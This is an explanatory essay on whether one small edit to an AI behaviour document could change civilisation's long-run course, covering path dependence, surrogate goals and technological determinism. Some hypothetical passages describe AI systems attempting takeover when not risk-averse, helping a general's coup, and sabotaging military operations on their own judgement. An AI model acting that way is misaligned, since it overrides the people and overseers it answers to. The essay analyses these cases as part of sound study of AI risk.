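# Whether a single small technical change could alter the long-run course of human civilisation through AI

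## What the question asks

Companies that build AI systems write down how they want those systems to behave, and they revise these documents several times a year. Suppose one of them adds the sentence "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics." The edit takes an afternoon, and few people outside the company notice it. Some writers on the long-term future think a change of about this size could alter how human civilisation goes for centuries or longer, and others think it would have no lasting effect. The dispute is about what would have to be true for the sentence to matter in a thousand years.

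The sentence comes from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its AI system, Claude. Anthropic gives it as an example of a rule that could go wrong. A model that learned to follow the rule even when it did the person no good might come to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about the person in front of it, and that trait could then spread to conversations that aren't about feelings. Anthropic describes this as its "present understanding" of training, which is weaker than a finding, but it shows why a developer might worry about a one-line rule. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, put the whole document at 84 pages, so one sentence is probably less than a thousandth of the text.

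Edits like this are routine. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four updates to its equivalent document, the Model Spec, between September 2025 and August 2026. The October 2025 update added a section discouraging emotional reliance on the assistant. The August 2026 update clarified how the assistant should handle false premises and removed outdated guidance for older models. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the result.

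### How a sentence gets into an AI system

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which together turn text into a prediction of what comes next. In training, a program shows the model a passage, compares its prediction with the real continuation, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this over an enormous body of human writing. The trained model can continue almost any text but has no settled way of treating a person who asks it for help.

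Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as model answers to difficult questions or pairs of answers with the better one marked. Once the product is running, the developer can also place standing written instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of every conversation. A system prompt does not change the model's weights, and it stops working when the developer deletes it.

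Developers make small choices at every stage, such as which texts to include, how large each adjustment to the weights should be, who ranks the answers and how to word the instructions. The behaviour document mainly affects the model during fine-tuning. Anthropic explained in January 2026 that Claude uses the constitution to produce training material, including conversations where the document might be relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. Adding one sentence may therefore change many training examples. The link is looser at OpenAI, which describes its Model Spec as written mainly for human readers and admits that training may lag behind the latest version, so a new sentence there may not affect any model for a while.

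Some small changes happen by accident. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time its GPT-5.2 model spent reasoning at two of its settings, and unintentionally lowered a third. It restored the third on 4 February, 25 days later. Most small technical changes are probably more like this than like the founding of a religion, so any that altered the long-run course of civilisation would be exceptions.

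The long-run argument is mainly about AI character, meaning the stable dispositions that shape how an AI system acts in ethically significant situations. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, use the term in *The importance of AI character*. They count the system prompt and any output filters as part of the character, along with the weights. By that definition, the sentence about professional help could change an AI's character whether it was introduced through fine-tuning or a standing instruction.

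### What the words cover

The answer depends a good deal on what counts as small, as technical, as long-run and as altering.

A small technical change here means a choice about how to build a system. The choice takes few resources, a few people could make it, and it looks minor when they do. Judging size by how the choice looked at the time keeps the question open. If we went by length, "Obey the chief executive in everything" would be even smaller than the sentence about professional help, yet hardly anyone would be surprised if it turned out to matter. No small change could ever alter history if we judged size by consequences, because any change that did would be large by definition. Our test is still imprecise, because a choice looks less minor to someone who has spent a month thinking about it, as the people who write these documents have.

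"Technical" restricts the question to changes in how the system works. It excludes who owns the company, what the law allows and whether to build the system at all. If the question included these, the answer would easily be yes, but we would learn little about AI design. A sentence in a behaviour document is a borderline case, since its content is moral and only the way it takes effect is technical. It counts here because it changes training. A stricter definition that allowed only code and numerical settings would leave fewer candidates and make the claim harder to defend.

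"Long-run" means centuries or longer. The claim is easy to defend over ten years, since an AI that habitually referred people to professionals across hundreds of millions of conversations would change what a fair number of them do. It is harder to defend over a thousand years, because the effect has to survive everything else that happens. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) uses a stricter standard, under which effects must last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, which it assumes is long. An effect that lasted five hundred years and then faded could count as long-run in the sense used here but fail Forethought's test.

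To say that the sentence altered something is to make a claim about what would have happened if the developer had not added it. If a colleague would have added the same words a month later, then the first author only made them arrive a month earlier, however much good or harm they went on to do. The answer also depends on how big a difference has to be to count. On the loosest reading, nearly every act alters the long run, because a conversation that lasts ten minutes longer changes who meets whom and, after a generation or two, which people exist. An AI developer's sentence is then no different from most other acts. The question is only interesting if "alter" refers to broad features of civilisation, such as who holds power, which values powerful people and institutions act on, and whether anyone survives.

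### Four links from a sentence to a changed future

Four conditions must hold for the sentence to matter in a thousand years and for its author to have been able to intend that: behaviour, uptake, persistence and foresight.

**Behaviour.** The change must alter what the system does, and writing a sentence down does not guarantee this. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from its own document. Besides the lag in training, a model can be taught the wrong thing by accident, and its training can never cover every situation. Generalisation, the way a model behaves in situations unlike those in its training, can also go wrong, because a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. OpenAI's document also separates hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which the user can change. If the line about professional help were a default, the system would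 stop following it when a user asked.

**Uptake.** Developers must keep the change, and it must spread. Anthropic says that its constitution is likely to change in important ways and that parts of it may later look deeply wrong, so any given sentence may not last. But Anthropic has also released the text under a licence that lets anybody copy it for any purpose without permission, so a rival that liked the sentence could adopt it for free.

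The effect must **persist**, whether or not the words do. A sentence could disappear from every document while its effect carried on, for instance if people who grew up with cautious machines wrote that caution into law. It could also stay in every document and do nothing. The usual worry is that the effect will "wash out", fading until the long-run outcome is what it would have been anyway. Forethought calls this one of the most common objections to trying to improve the far future by any means other than preventing extinction. Its answer relies partly on the possibility that AI will let institutions keep their goals far longer than humans can.

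Someone must be able to foresee which way the change will push. The line about professional help is presumably meant to protect people in distress. But if Anthropic is right about how such a rule might generalise, it could produce a system that protects itself at their expense.

Whether a small change could alter history depends on behaviour, uptake and persistence. Foresight matters for whether anyone could use such a change on purpose. A historian would need only the first three links, since many people have changed the world without meaning to. Forethought also needs foresight because it is asking what is worth working on now, so it requires that an effect predictably change the expected value of the future.

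An invented case shows how the links combine. Say there is a 0.3 chance that the new sentence changes the system's behaviour in some way that matters. Given that it does, say there is a 0.2 chance that developers keep the change and that it spreads. Given both, say there is a 0.1 chance that the effect persists for a thousand years. Then the chance that the sentence alters the long run is

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006,

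or about 1 in 167. Nobody has measured any of these numbers.

A chance of 0.006, normally small enough to ignore, might justify an afternoon of extra thought here because everything that comes afterwards is at stake. If developers made a hundred such changes, each with the same chance and independent of the rest, the probability that at least one altered the long run would be 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰, or about 45 per cent. Independence is a generous assumption, since one company's failure could undo all hundred changes. Still, the calculation shows that "some small change will probably matter" is a very different claim from "this small change will probably matter", and a person can accept the first while rejecting the second.

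The figure is very sensitive to the three chances, though. Halving each of them lowers the product to 0.00075, while doubling each raises it to 0.048, 64 times the lower result. Nobody has a record of thousand-year outcomes to help choose between the two. The chances also depend on one another. A change that alters behaviour a lot is easier to notice and therefore easier to reverse, so raising the 0.3 may be a reason to lower the 0.2. The calculation also covers only one route. A published sentence might influence a regulator or a rival company without changing the model it was written for.

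The expected benefit also depends on how well one can predict whether a lasting effect would be good. Suppose that a lasting effect would be equally large whether good or bad, and let *p* be the chance that it is good. The expected benefit is then 0.006 × (2*p* − 1), in units of that effect. This is 0.0012 when *p* is 0.6 and zero when *p* is 0.5. In the second case, effects on the distant future provide no reason to prefer adding the sentence to leaving it out.

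### Path dependence, lock-in and sensitivity

Three ideas tend to run together in discussions of this subject, and a small change needs different things from each.

Path dependence means that a later outcome depends on earlier events, including chance ones, and not only on present conditions. The economic historian Douglas Puffert illustrates it with railway track. George Stephenson, the British railway engineer, had worked with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, and he used it for the new railways without reassessing what width would be best. More than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although engineers have usually favored a broader gauge. One reason is increasing returns, which means that an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. A new line, for example, benefits from matching the lines it connects to. Puffert contrasts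 path dependence with path-independent processes, which reach the same outcome whatever happens along the way, so a small change has no lasting effect.

Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. Forethought adapts this definition from Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, and it allows for much later change. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligent AI arrived, the winner's system of government might change dramatically over the following centuries, but its victory would still have narrowed the range of likely futures. Lock-in in this sense is a strong form of path dependence, with no sharp line between the two. An early design habit that made one future somewhat likelier but left the others open would be path dependence without lock-in. Economists who write about technical standards use "lock-in"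 slightly differently, to mean a stable state that nobody can profitably leave.

In a system that is sensitive to tiny disturbances, a minute difference now produces large differences in detail later. For example, a slight disturbance to the air can change which days it rains next month without changing the climate. Proof that AI systems are sensitive to small changes in training would therefore support the claim that such a change can alter how a system behaves, but not that the change would be widely adopted or that its effects would last.

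However, sensitivity can combine with lock-in. Forethought compares history to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always settles into one slot. If history is like this, constant upheaval in the past doesn't imply that upheaval will continue for ever. A light touch while the wheel is spinning may well decide where the ball ends up, but the person who gives it cannot choose the slot, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to steer history.

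The main positions differ on these links. Some people think one design choice could be decisive. They argue that a few companies are now setting the character of systems that will take part in most important decisions, and that some of those settings will carry over into whatever follows. Others give more weight to larger forces, and expect competition and users' demands to pull AI systems towards much the same behaviour whatever any one developer writes. They include technological determinists, who hold that physical and economic constraints largely fix which technologies appear and what they do to society. A third group accepts that a small change might alter the long run but denies that anyone has adequate grounds for judging whether its total effects would be good or bad, which philosophers call cluelessness.

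## The view that one design choice could be decisive

The case for this view starts with MacAskill and Davidson's forecast that AI systems, as they improve, will take part in almost all of the most important decisions. The systems will advise presidents and chief executives, draft laws, research new technologies and run whole organisations, perhaps including armies. People may keep the final say for some time, but if the same adviser writes the briefing, lists the options and recommends one of them, it has already done much of the deciding.

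AI companies currently have wide latitude in choosing what these advisers are like. MacAskill and Davidson argue that if highly capable AI arrives quickly, the companies will in effect be hiring the future workforce for all of humanity, from a wider range of personalities than humans have. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, MacAskill agreed that even in the leading companies, only a few people have primary responsibility for these personalities. Many of the choices those people make would count as small technical changes.

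### Ordinary conversations and rare crises

A small difference in an AI's character could matter because its effects add up across many conversations. Suppose 50 million people ask an assistant how to vote, and its habit of raising one issue first leads one in 500 of them to switch candidates. In this invented example, the habit changes 100,000 votes, enough to settle a close election, without any single conversation looking odd. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill puts moral reflection in the same category, along with whether people come to see AI systems as tools or as beings with moral status. A gradual change in what people think is right might alter a civilisation for centuries, which a single election rarely does, although later habits could reverse that change.

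Other differences in character would show only in a crisis, which MacAskill and Davidson illustrate with two historical cases. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite alert that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Protocol required him to report an attack, but he correctly judged that the alarm was false and did not pass it on. In 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow ordered the Alpha Group, a special forces unit, to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed.

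Both examples depend on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. MacAskill and Davidson think a report from Petrov would very likely have triggered full retaliation, but his superiors might have doubted the alert too. Petrov also differs from an AI system in that nobody designed him. Still, his disposition may have made no visible difference for years before it suddenly mattered a great deal. An AI system doing his job would have some such disposition, and a developer would have put it there, perhaps without thinking about missiles.

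One of MacAskill and Davidson's paired scenarios comes close to showing the effect of a single small change. A general planning a coup tells the AI system managing the creation of a new regiment to make the regiment loyal to him alone and capable of breaking the law. In the first version, the system obeys the law itself but has no rule against creating other AI systems that don't, so it does as he asks. In the second, it detects the planned coup, refuses and reports him. One missing sentence in a behaviour document could account for the difference, and the two systems might behave alike in every earlier conversation. MacAskill and Davidson don't claim that an AI system should always choose the ethical course over the obedient one, only that a great deal depends on which it chooses.

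Their argument also covers cases where training gives an AI system goals its developer never intended. The developer might still have made the system averse to risk. Suppose the system can attempt a takeover, with a 50 per cent chance of getting everything it wants and otherwise nothing, or accept a deal that guarantees it 30 per cent of what it wants. If it values outcomes in proportion to how much it gets, the attempt is worth 0.5 and the deal 0.3, so it makes the attempt. If it values them by the square root of how much it gets, the attempt is still worth 0.5 but the deal is worth about 0.55, so it takes the deal. The system has the same goal in both cases, and only the function it uses to value outcomes differs. Developers don't write a language model's preferences as a formula, though, and it is an open question whether training could produce an aversion to risk that persists even when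 the system ends up with the wrong goal.

MacAskill and Davidson think most of the expected impact comes before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. They allow that a character chosen today might carry over into superintelligence, in which case writing an AI's constitution would be "like writing instructions to god", but their main argument doesn't depend on this possibility.

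### The argument from copying

The training of one AI model could affect the long-run future far more than the upbringing of one human adviser, because a company can run the same model in a great many places at once. In *Eight Magic Lamps*, a short piece of fiction about points of leverage in history, Ngo (2023) imagines up to a million copies of one model running the biggest companies, advising leaders and developing the next generation of AI. Every copy has the original's values, so a small change in those values "could echo across the far future".

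Elementary statistics makes the point more exact. Suppose each of *n* advisers makes an error of typical size σ (the standard deviation), as likely to go one way as the other. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average error has a typical size of σ/√*n*. For a million advisers that is a thousandth of σ. If the advisers are copies that all make the same error, nothing cancels and the average error is still σ. In between, if the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of ρ, the typical size of the average error is

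σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

With ρ at 0.1 and a million advisers, this is about 0.32σ. Adding more advisers can't remove the shared part of the error, even when that part is fairly small.

People share errors too, since they read the same newspapers and grow up in the same cultures. Copies of a model receive different instructions and talk to different users, which keeps the correlation between their errors, ρ, below 1. People and copies therefore differ in how strongly their errors are correlated. Dividing the work equally among four unrelated models would halve the typical error compared with using one, but four independent sources of judgement would still be unusually few by human standards.

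Copying would also remove a safeguard against coups. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If one AI model instead fills all ten posts, and there is a 10 per cent chance that its character leads it to refuse, the chance that all ten obey rises to 90 per cent. Copying would also help a developer who gets the character right, because one sentence that made the model refuse would stop all ten commanders.

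A company can also correct copies of a model more easily than anyone can correct people, because it can replace every instance it runs if it finds a flaw. Anthropic argues similarly for human oversight in its constitution, saying that training is imperfect, so people must be able to find and fix harmful values "before they proliferate". Oversight of this kind only helps if someone notices the flaw in time. In his story, Ngo supposes that by the time a model reaches general intelligence, its developers may be unable to identify its motivations or trace them to anything in its training. At the end, he refers readers to another story, *The Gods of Straight Lines*, for a counterpoint.

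### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals are a more specific candidate for a decisive design choice. Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016 at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a group that studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the name in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

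If an AI system controls valuable resources, other systems may have a reason to extort it, and the most effective threats might be to harm the people whose preferences it serves. Baumann suggests giving such a system an additional goal that concerns something nobody cares about, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If the system gives this goal enough weight, an extortionist can threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill someone. The system may still give in, but if it refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, nobody is killed.

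Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, use a more everyday case. A rival tells a business to leave the local market, or else it will spend $100 on adverts attacking the business. The owner has told his AI agent to treat a threat to burn $100 exactly as it would treat the threat of adverts. With some invented payoffs, the possible outcomes are:

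| Outcome | Owner | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in | −60 | +80 |
| Agent refuses, rival runs the adverts | −200 | −100 |
| Agent refuses, rival burns $100 | 0 | −100 |

Suppose the agent gives in 70 per cent of the time, and the rival always carries out its threat when the agent refuses. If the rival threatens adverts, the owner's expected loss is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 200 = 102. If it threatens to burn money, his expected loss is only 0.7 × 60 = 42. The rival's expected gain is 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 100 = 26 either way. If the agent gives in with probability *q*, the surrogate goal reduces the owner's expected loss by 200 × (1 − *q*) and leaves the rival's expected gain unchanged. The owner and the rival can see this without agreeing on *q*. Game theorists call this a safe Pareto improvement, because it makes someone better off and nobody worse off, however the players would have behaved.

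The addition might take a paragraph of instructions, and it should have no effect in ordinary use. Its long-run importance would come from the worst cases. If powerful AI systems ever carried out threats against the people other systems served, the harm could be enormous, and this change would have redirected those threats to something harmless.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can act as if they had such a goal. They compiled 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and sampled each model 20 times per scenario to see how often it gave in. Telling a model to adopt the goal worked poorly, but a three-step procedure worked much better. In separate prompts, the model checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and then responds without any mention of surrogate goals. Fine-tuning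 matched responses to ordinary threats slightly better but had more side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn for reasons other than a threat, fine-tuned models changed their behaviour by roughly 9 per cent, compared with 1 to 5 per cent for the three-step procedure.

The experiment used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of that period, which developers have long since surpassed. Some of them never gave in to threats in preliminary runs, so the researchers had to write a prompt that made their responses more varied. The agent could only give in or refuse, and no threatener could choose which threat to make. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that a developer could produce the behaviour, but they do not show whether anyone would switch to the harmless threat.

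A threatener will target the surrogate goal only if it believes the goal is real. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that observers learn an agent's values largely from its actions. An agent that keeps avoiding death evidently values survival. But a good surrogate goal shouldn't affect ordinary behaviour, so it leaves no evidence of this kind, and a sceptical extortionist will threaten what the agent is known to care about. The agent could try to prove its sincerity by spending money on a campaign against platinum spheres, but that would be wasteful. Baumann hopes that developers can instead build AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect. Even then, a threatener may privately know that the real threat is easier for it to carry out. The owner could make the surrogate threat more attractive, but only by making extortion more profitable.

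A surrogate goal also changes what the owner wants from his agent. In the example, refusing used to risk a loss of 200, so it made sense to give in at a cost of 60. Once the rival is threatening to burn its own money, the owner loses nothing when the agent refuses, so he would like it to refuse every time. A rival that foresees this will go back to adverts, and may now face a more stubborn agent than before. The owner could promise to keep the 70 per cent he would have chosen if surrogate goals did not exist, but it is hard to prove what that choice would have been. The problem can arise even if nobody cheats, because owners whose agents happened to bargain harder would do better, and others would copy them. The objection is weaker for a single isolated encounter, or for an agent that can commit to its whole policy in advance.

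Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considered a similar idea independently, thought it failed because the surrogate goal would be unstable. An agent that truly cares about spheres has a reason to protect them with another surrogate goal, or to delete the first one to avoid the threats. Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its goals as they are, though he concedes that this may not be satisfactory.

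Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, ask more generally when improvements of this kind exist. They let players make binding agreements before a game begins. In one example, a version of Chicken, two players each choose to dare or swerve. Each gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. The players agree on substitute actions and side payments that move every payoff halfway to 5, so the −9 becomes −2 and the 3 becomes 4. Because this halves all the differences between payoffs, the new game has the same strategic structure, and the players have no reason within the game to play it differently. If players can also sell an outsider a contract that depends on the result, improvements exist in nearly every game except those in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

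These theorems assume that players can make binding commitments and that they will play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption looks doubtful if an owner can choose a tougher agent after hearing about the scheme. A surrogate goal would therefore need much more than a paragraph of instructions. Other powerful agents would have to be able to verify it, and the owner would have to keep the agent's bargaining style unchanged.

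### Choices that AI research may already have locked in

Surrogate goals are still a proposal, but if small technical choices can be decisive, AI research might already contain one that has become hard to reverse. An AI safety researcher who asked colleagues for examples first acknowledged that many of the best historical cases of a small group setting a lasting course, such as the founding of religions and the writing of the US constitution, were not technological.

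His first example was the choice of programming language. Researchers write almost all machine learning code in Python. If they had settled on OCaml, whose strict type checking catches certain mistakes before a program runs, some software errors would be less likely. But he thought it very unlikely that such an error would make advanced AI go catastrophically wrong. Even in hindsight, he found it hard to see how anyone could have steered the field towards OCaml.

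The other example came from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to increase a numerical score called the reward. Researchers usually wrote the rule for the reward by hand, and it is easy to leave something out when the task is complicated. They could instead have the system learn the reward from human behaviour or judgements, which he thought was probably safer. He imagined researchers getting used to patching their rules by hand, and producing software libraries and textbook chapters on how to do it, until someone combined the results into a dangerously capable system. He considered this example weak too, since researchers would switch to learned rewards if a leading laboratory clearly showed that they worked better. Language model developers have adopted something similar by training partly on rankings of answers.

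Python is probably not an example of a decisive design choice, because it makes too little difference to what AI systems do. Hand-written reward is not one either, because researchers can abandon it when something else works better. A short brainstorm that found no better example is only weak evidence that none exists, but the view still lacks a convincing case from AI's history.

### What the view assumes about the four links

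The view assumes that developers can give an AI system the dispositions they write down, and that these will hold in situations that were not in its training. The general's coup is a hard test of this assumption because developers can simulate a coup but can't test the system in a real one beforehand.

The view assumes that the changed model does a large share of the important work or that other developers adopt the change. MacAskill and Davidson grant that competition narrows the range of possible AI characters but think it leaves room for choice. A published document may also spread without anyone deciding to copy it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's text and the discussion of it will end up in the training data of later models, including those of other companies, and that nobody can cleanly filter them out. However, a model can learn what a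 document contains without behaving as it recommends.

On this view, the sentence itself doesn't have to last, as long as the trait that stopped the general is present when something else becomes permanent. But past coups, successful or not, have seldom settled anything for a thousand years, so the view also assumes that AI will make some political outcomes far more durable than they have been.

Foresight matters only to someone trying to choose the right change, and another of MacAskill and Davidson's scenarios suggests how hard that could be. In it, a company trains a model with an exemplary character, and the armed forces adopt it widely. The model reasonably concludes that one operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses the company of building an ideological weapon, and the armed forces switch to a competitor's model that simply follows instructions.

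## The view that larger forces settle the outcome

In that scenario the armed forces end up with an obedient system, even though the first company tried to give them something else. A technological determinist would say this is typical. If enough buyers want something that is physically possible, somebody will supply it, and a developer who refuses loses the business without changing the result.

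Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that people will invent roughly the same things in roughly the same order, whatever anyone now decides. This is about as strong a version of the view as anyone has put forward. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers can slow the stream but can't stop it from reaching the valley floor. In AI, they expect systems that replace workers entirely to win out over tools that only assist them. For example, a cleaner with a vacuum has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

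The three founded Mechanize, a company whose business is automating work, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Their conclusion suits the company, because if full automation is coming anyway, nobody need feel responsible for speeding it up. This interest is a reason to check the evidence carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### The evidence for inevitability

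In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, without knowing of each other, worked out how to smelt aluminium by passing an electric current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. The industry still uses their process. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly first ran a jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone on 14 February 1876, the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice that a patent application would follow, for an almost identical design.

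Barnett and colleagues infer that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. As a recent example, they estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Their other evidence comes from societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years. Both had irrigated fields, street grids around central plazas, currency, the number zero, tax officials, a hereditary nobility and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues conclude that the problems societies face often have only one efficient solution. They compare this to the similar camera-like eyes that evolved independently in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives.

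Barnett and colleagues conclude that people can't forgo a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, which is a narrower claim than the stream metaphor suggests. The United States has built little nuclear power in recent decades, but they think this was easy to give up because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do nearly the same job at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. When the US government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, the attempt collapsed within five years. People have so far refrained from human cloning, but it has been feasible for only about a generation, and they argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage.

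### Competition as the mechanism

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism, which he called military–economic adaptationism, that could explain the pattern in these cases. Societies compete for wealth and military power. When one adopts a useful technology, it gains an advantage, and the others have to copy it or fall behind. As this repeats, the technologies that remain in use are the ones that helped their owners compete, even if nobody wanted that result. Dafoe also argued that determinists and their critics can both be right at different scales. Engineers in a single laboratory make real choices, but over several centuries competition may decide which of those choices survive.

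Most countries rely on technology invented abroad, so their main decision is how fast to adopt it. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption, because a country that lags is vulnerable to attack or coercion. This supports Dafoe's mechanism, although it concerns how fast a technology spreads, not which version spreads.

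In a simple model, competition of this kind selects for features that affect performance and has no effect on the rest. Suppose 1 per cent of an economy uses design A and the rest uses design B, and that A's users grow 5 per cent a year faster. After 100 years A has about 57 per cent of the economy, and after 200 years more than 99 per cent. If A's users grow only 0.1 per cent a year faster, A has only about 1.2 per cent after 200 years, and if the designs perform equally well, its share stays at 1 per cent. An AI system's habit of recommending professional help might lose its developer some users, attract some or make no difference, and in the last case competition would not affect whether the habit spread.

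Competition also hasn't always been this strong. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner wrote about the subject in 1967 and again in a later essay, which Maas quotes in *No True Scotland*. Heilbroner thought technical change looked more contingent before capitalism, because no "economic force field" guided how people applied it. He believed historians could say much more about the path of technology in the nineteenth-century United States than in ancient China or Rome. This weakens the comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish, but not the determinist's case about AI, because AI companies do face these economic pressures.

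### How often inventors duplicate one another

Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who held that independent multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once need special explanation. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas documented 150 cases in 1922, and Merton found 261 in 1961. He noticed that people had been rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery since at least the early nineteenth century. *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010) describes 1,546 cases that the psychologist Dean Simonton assembled from several lists, and takes them as evidence that inventors are more or less interchangeable. The legal scholar Mark Lemley thinks simultaneous invention is common enough to undermine the usual justification for patents. He argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that if patents should reward only what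 others could not have invented, the United States should issue very few, but it was issuing about 200,000 a year.

These lists can't show how common duplication is, however long they get. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that nobody who compiled one tried to survey all ideas, including those that only one person had. The lists also leave out the ideas that nobody had. Suppose that, over some period, each of 1,000 possible inventions attracts one independent inventor on average, purely at random. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for random events, about 368 would attract nobody, 368 exactly one inventor and 264 two or more. A historian who listed those 264 could conclude that invention is inevitable, because the 368 that nobody made would leave no record.

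Clancy therefore looked for studies that start from a nearly complete set of ideas. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If respondents were halfway through their projects on average, about 2.5 per cent of projects would end that way. Structural biologists deposit almost all their protein models in one database, and in 2.9 per cent of cases separate teams had worked on the same or closely related proteins. Between 1998 and 2014 the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02 per cent of successful applications.

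He then estimates how long it would take for somebody else to publish a dropped idea. If the chance is 2 to 3 per cent each year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that invention follows quickly. Over longer periods, however, the calculation begins to support the determinist. At 2.5 per cent a year, the chance that nobody has published the idea after 200 years is below 1 per cent. Clancy's estimate for patented inventions is lower, at up to 8 per cent per decade, and at that rate nobody else would have come up with about half of them after 80 years. These longer projections assume a constant rate, which is doubtful because later knowledge may make an idea obvious or lead everyone away from it.

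Clancy also thinks duplication is relatively common for ideas that people already know will be big, the kind Barnett and colleagues care about. A machine that can do any job is surely one of these, and several companies are racing to build it. But a small technical change looks minor when someone makes it, so few people are likely to compete to make the same one. The evidence of multiple discovery is therefore strongest for AI as a whole and much weaker for a particular sentence in a behaviour document. A colleague might still add a similar sentence later, but the history of the telephone gives little reason to expect it.

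### Societies that took different routes

*Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) is the best-known reply to Mechanize. Luke Drago, who co-founded another start-up, Workshop Labs, agrees that each technology depends on earlier ones and that many people may see the next step at once, but he denies that everyone takes the same steps. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the things that civilisations developed independently, yet people in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys and had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs.

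A determinist can reply that Mexico eventually got the wheel. Drago thinks this confuses the spread of a technology with its invention. Europeans brought their carts with them, so the wheel's arrival doesn't show that Mesoamericans would have started using it on their own. If every later arrival counted as proof that a technology had to appear, no evidence could count against determinism.

Even when people did invent something, it could take them a very long time. An Asterisk essay describes a "historical tech tree", a chart of more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old and water clocks go back at least 3,500 years, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after mechanical clocks appeared in Europe. People could presumably have made hourglasses more than a thousand years before they did.

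The determinist could use Heilbroner's limit and say that competition in premodern societies was too weak to drive the development of inventions. But the determinist would then also have to give up the resemblance between the Aztecs and the Spanish, which is half of the argument. Maas warns against dismissing societies that don't fit the theory as not truly technological, because a theory that can always do this is impossible to test. He would include premodern cases, whether they show convergence or divergence, and weigh each one.

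Wartime science provides a more recent test. During the First World War, scientists had trouble getting journals from enemy countries, and the share of their citations going to enemy work fell by 85 per cent. Clancy describes a study which found that scientists on opposing sides worked on similar topics before the war, but that the titles of their papers grew less alike in each year of the fighting. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subfields that American mathematicians barely touched. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when contact with a Soviet colleague gave him access to a body of work on it.

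Both sides in the Cold War were industrial states under intense military competition, so weak competition doesn't explain why their mathematics diverged. However, Clancy cautions that it is far from clear whether renewed contact greatly changed the quality of mathematics. Each side may have missed many results but needed few of them.

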